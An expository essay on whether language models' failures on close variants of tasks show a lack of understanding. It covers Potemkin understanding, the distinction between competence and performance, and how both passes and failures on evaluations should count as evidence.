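Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the difference between the two routes with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a limited number of fall times. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. EQUATION scores lower on a certain test, 76% to LOOK-UP's 83%, because its formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who thinks understanding means performing well on the test will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who thinks it means having the right internal model will prefer EQUATION. Further measurements on the same test can't settle their disagreement.

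A new question helps more. For a time that isn't in its table, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION works as before. Both kinds of account can therefore treat variants as important, but for different reasons:

| Account or added requirement | What understanding consists in | What failure on a close variant shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Doing the right thing across a range of cases | Part of the understanding is missing |
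| Internal model | Representing how the parts of the subject depend on one another | The model may be missing or unused |
| History | Having acquired the ability or model through the right contact with the subject | Nothing directly |
| Experience | Having certain feelings or sensations | Nothing directly |

Chen and colleagues treat the last two as requirements that a philosopher might add to either of the others. Some well-known arguments against machine understanding depend on these requirements. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use correctly although it has never been tickled. Anyone who denies understanding for that reason would also deny it to a model that got every variant right, so brittleness adds nothing to their argument.

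Researchers also disagree about the more basic question of whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed.

### Degrees and kinds of understanding

Most accounts of understanding allow for degrees, but the argument treats it as something a system either has or lacks. On an ability account, a system understands a task better if it succeeds in a broader range of cases. On a model account, it understands the task better if its internal model contains more basic principles. If understanding comes in degrees, the first premise is then only that better understanding goes with handling more variants. At most, it follows that a brittle model understands the task less well than its original score would lead us to believe.

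In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands a property of a subject if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject and supports reliable prediction. He thinks neural networks often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn is only weakly unified. We could expect such a system to do well in most cases but fail in some closely related ones.

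Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each requiring a different structure inside the network. Conceptual understanding requires an internal representation that connects the many forms in which one thing can appear. Their main example is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. When researchers raised this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude wrote that it was the bridge, so the pattern affected what the model wrote. Understanding the state of the world requires connections between these representations, for example to represent the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts with a rule.

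They add that the better mechanisms don't replace the cruder ones. A single model can contain a general circuit, a set of rough rules and some memorised text, and any of them may produce the answer to a particular question. A failure on one variant then shows which mechanism produced that answer, and the model may still have a better one.

This fits the known arithmetic circuits, but the evidence is weaker at the top of the hierarchy. The clearest compact circuit, for clock arithmetic, comes from a small network trained on a single task, while ordinary language models subtract with many partial rules. Whether a large enough set of partial rules amounts to understanding subtraction depends on how we define understanding, so more measurements won't settle it.

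### Potemkin understanding

Teachers rarely test students on every variant of a task. A student who can define a haiku as a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables will probably recognise one, so teachers usually accept the definition as enough. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a correct definition from a language model also shows that it can apply the concept.

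They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. People's mistaken interpretations form a small, orderly set. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition, write the wrong poems and accept the wrong examples, all in the same way. It therefore takes only a few well-chosen questions to expose every human misunderstanding. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone:

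if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*

A model might answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have an interpretation other than f*. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the painted villages that supposedly hid poverty from Catherine the Great. A test designed for people is valid for models if models misunderstand in the same ways as people. It is also valid if models misunderstand in other ways, as long as each of those misunderstandings causes at least one wrong answer to the keystone questions.

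In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. To measure how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

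| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is double the error rate, so that a model that guesses between yes and no scores 1.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. It halves all three rates to correct for this, but the researchers doubled only the first. Its better objections are that students also memorise definitions they can't use, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either, and that the study has no human results for comparison. The post's author nonetheless guesses that people would make fewer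 errors than the models, and accepts the study as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

The lack of a human comparison matters most for the harder tasks. Some of the game theory questions asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory. Claude 3.5 failed none of the writing tasks on psychological biases, which asked for a scenario that showed two biases and avoided a third. A student who could define Pareto optimality would still need to work out the table on paper. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose those examples to make that point.

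A stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, made a model only slightly more likely to get all ten further questions right. But someone with an independent 90% chance on each question would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

Another of their experiments needs no comparison with humans. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 31%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 1.5% and 2%. A model that contradicts its own examples about a third of the time can't be applying one stable interpretation of the concept, even a wrong one.

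The same reasoning models also did badly on a test in which they wrote questions, answered them, and then graded the answers, after inserting a subtle error into some of them. The grades differed from what they should have been in 33% of cases for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers call these figures lower bounds on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count wrong answers that the model approves. But a grader can miss a small error through carelessness, so the test sets a lower bound on inconsistency rather than on misunderstanding.

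The theory behind potemkins also weakens the argument from brittleness. If models go wrong in different ways from people, both their successes and their failures on a human test are weaker evidence about understanding than a person's would be. A student who can't count the syllables in a haiku probably hasn't grasped what a syllable is, but a language model reads chunks of spelling and never hears the words, so it could know what a haiku is and still miscount.

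### Competence and performance

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Psychologists already do this for people. A student may fail an exam on a subject she knows because she is nervous, or pass one on a subject she doesn't know by cheating. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), researchers who study language models almost always apply the distinction in one direction. They warn that a model may score well without being competent, but seldom that a competent model may score badly.

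Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, a definition meant to avoid attributing human knowledge to a machine. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can keep a competent model from meeting that standard.

One is a demand of the test that is unrelated to the ability under study. To find out whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", a tester can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to answer a question about grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its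 performance.

Unequal test conditions can create the same problem. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Models can also fail because they lack working space. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it may be unable to solve a problem with many steps unless it can write some of them down. For example, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same parameters and the same question, the model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after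 more.

The last kind is interference, in which one mechanism disrupts another. Memorised answers still limited the clock-arithmetic network's performance after it had learned the general method.

People often make such allowances for each other. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers may ignore people's slips when they assess human competence, but demand near-perfect scores from a machine. The argument from brittleness would also imply that the schoolchildren who calculated the captain's age from his sheep and goats didn't understand addition, yet few teachers would conclude this.

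### When an excuse is testable

A critic can answer that no result could refute this defence if the defender can always find another obstacle to blame. If tokenisation doesn't explain a failure, the format might, and if the format doesn't, perhaps the model needed more time or something it had memorised interfered.

The reply is useful only if the defender names the obstacle and accepts a test of it. Millière and Rathkopf supply part of such a test by requiring that an obstacle lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. For example, answering questions about grammar is independent of following grammatical rules, but noticing whether anyone bought the candles isn't independent of understanding Maya's problem. The dispute over altered alphabets was about this second condition, since the two sides disagreed on whether keeping track of positions was part of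 the task.

Removing the obstacle should restore performance if the model has the ability, and help much less if it doesn't. Calderon and colleagues' study of stored facts comes close to meeting this standard. When models were given time to reason, they recovered far more of the facts they had encoded than of those they hadn't.

The transparent bag of popcorn is a harder case. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that Pi and colleagues found many errors on Ullman's altered stories disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied. On their reading, the models could represent beliefs but didn't infer that people can see through a transparent bag. A critic could answer that telling the model Sam can see the popcorn nearly gives away the answer. One way to decide would be to add the same sentence about transparent bags to a story in which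 Sam is blindfolded. A model that tracks what Sam believes should use the hint only when her eyes are uncovered.

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines competence in a way that makes the question of understanding testable by experiment. By this definition, a competent speaker's performance depends causally on the properties that matter for the task and not on other properties. Testing for this requires both kinds of test in CheckList, those where the answer must change and those where it must stay the same.

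It also helps to record more than a model's answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver has to change another grid in the same way. The models also had to state the rule. When the grids came as tables of numbers, o3 got 77% right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. When the grids came as pictures, o3 got 6% right, or 29% if it could run code.

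Judging the models by their stated rules gave different results from judging them by their scores. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration, even though the numbers were arbitrary labels. When the puzzles were presented as numbers, the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so the models' scores overstated their competence. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, the scores understated it, because many of the models' rules were right even when the finished grid was wrong.

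A model's account of its own reasoning can be false, but here the finished grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method merely because people don't use it, and they count a strange but general way of adding as real competence. Gemini's rule fails even by the standard of generality, because renumbering the colours could change its answer without changing the puzzle.

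Interference is the hardest excuse to assess. Some models did better when Malek and colleagues changed the chameleons in a puzzle to football fans, so those models probably had some competence in the logic all along. But someone who reads a question about chameleons and answers a more famous question hasn't understood what she was asked, even if she could have solved it. If interference explains a failure, the model may still be able to reason, but it didn't understand the question on that occasion.

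### Success on variants is evidence too

If failing a test counts against understanding, passing it has to count in favour. This follows from probability theory. Suppose that models which understand a task are less likely to fail a certain test than models which don't:

P(fail | understands) < P(fail | doesn't understand)

Every model either passes or fails, so each of these probabilities is 1 minus the probability of passing. It follows that

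P(pass | understands) > P(pass | doesn't understand)

A pass and a failure needn't be equally informative. Suppose a model that understands the task passes 95% of the time, and a model that doesn't passes 40% of the time with the help of cues. If the chance that a model understands is 50% beforehand, a failure lowers it to about 8%, while a pass raises it only to about 70%. If the tester removes most of the cues, so that a model without understanding passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance to about 90%. A sceptic can therefore reasonably give failures more weight than passes, but she must still give passes some weight, and more as testers remove cues.

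Keller and Eisenmann object to the selective use of evidence, which they trace to the belief that a mind either has an ability or lacks it. If that were true, one clear failure would show that a model lacks the ability, and a critic could attribute every success to memorisation. But if ability comes in degrees, any estimate of it has to count both successes and failures.

Anyone who took the failures of GPT-3.5 as evidence against understanding should, to be consistent, take the 2025 and 2026 results as evidence for it, at least in the tasks concerned. Several reasoning models kept almost all their accuracy when Huang and colleagues changed competition problems without changing the method needed to solve them. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios.

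### Whether wider training merely covers more variants

A sceptic may answer that newer models succeed because their training included more variants. Adding rows to LOOK-UP's table would similarly let it answer more questions without understanding falling objects any better.

How well this works depends on what the training is supposed to have covered. The training can't have covered every answer. If Maya packs between 2 and 99 boxes with between 2 and 99 candles in each, and sells any number from one candle to all of them, her question has about 24 million versions, even with the names unchanged. A model that gets nearly all of them right must be calculating in some way.

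The training may instead have covered every type of change. A model could learn one procedure for new numbers, another for irrelevant clauses and another for sales that didn't happen. This version of the objection is more plausible. If it is right, accuracy should drop sharply when a tester invents a type of change that the training didn't include. Consistent with this, GPT-4 did better in the number bases that programmers use than in rarer ones. The accuracy of a model with a general grasp of number bases should drop much less.

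Outsiders usually don't know which types of change a commercial model was trained on, so they can't tell exactly where its performance should drop. If the sceptic explains every new success by supposing that the training covered that type of change too, her claim becomes as untestable as that of a defender who excuses every failure. To make it testable, she has to name in advance a type of change on which the model will fail.

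Practice is also compatible with understanding. Children learn subtraction by working through many variants, and we don't take this as evidence that they don't understand it. It matters more whether what they learn extends beyond the cases they practised. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call a model's correlations "spurious", or its solutions shortcuts, if the model could do everything that human understanding does. It wouldn't on an ability account, but it might on an internal-model account if the model needed thousands of separate rules where a person needs one. However, a system that never failed would leave little behavioural evidence of this difference.

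### Understanding one task and understanding in general

The argument's conclusion is about "those tasks", but people often remember it as a claim about language models in general. Chen and colleagues recommend asking whether a particular system understands a particular subject, and specifying both. GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with a code-running program are different systems, and they gave different results on the altered alphabets. The class of language models includes systems that nobody has built yet, so the failures of a few existing ones can't establish what the whole class is unable to do.

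Claims about understanding should also specify what is being understood. A model that fails in base 9 may understand addition in base 10 well enough for any practical purpose while lacking the general idea of a number base. Keller and Eisenmann give two examples of conclusions they think go too far. The first is that reasoning models don't think, based on their failures on scaled-up logic puzzles. The second is Ullman's conclusion, based on a handful of altered stories, that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind.

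With these restrictions, the argument would look like this:

1. A system that understands a task well usually handles variants that are no harder, unless something unrelated to the task gets in the way.
2. This model often fails on such variants of this task, even after testers have removed the likely obstacles.
3. So this model probably doesn't understand this task well.

Evidence could now support or undermine each premise, but the conclusion covers only one model and one task. Extending it to models in general requires a further argument that failures on many tasks have a common cause which better training won't remove. Training by prediction is the usual candidate, and McCoy and colleagues found signs of its influence even in o1, where the probability of the answer still affected accuracy. But o1 was also far more accurate on rare tasks than earlier models, so these signs alone don't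 show that the cause is permanent.
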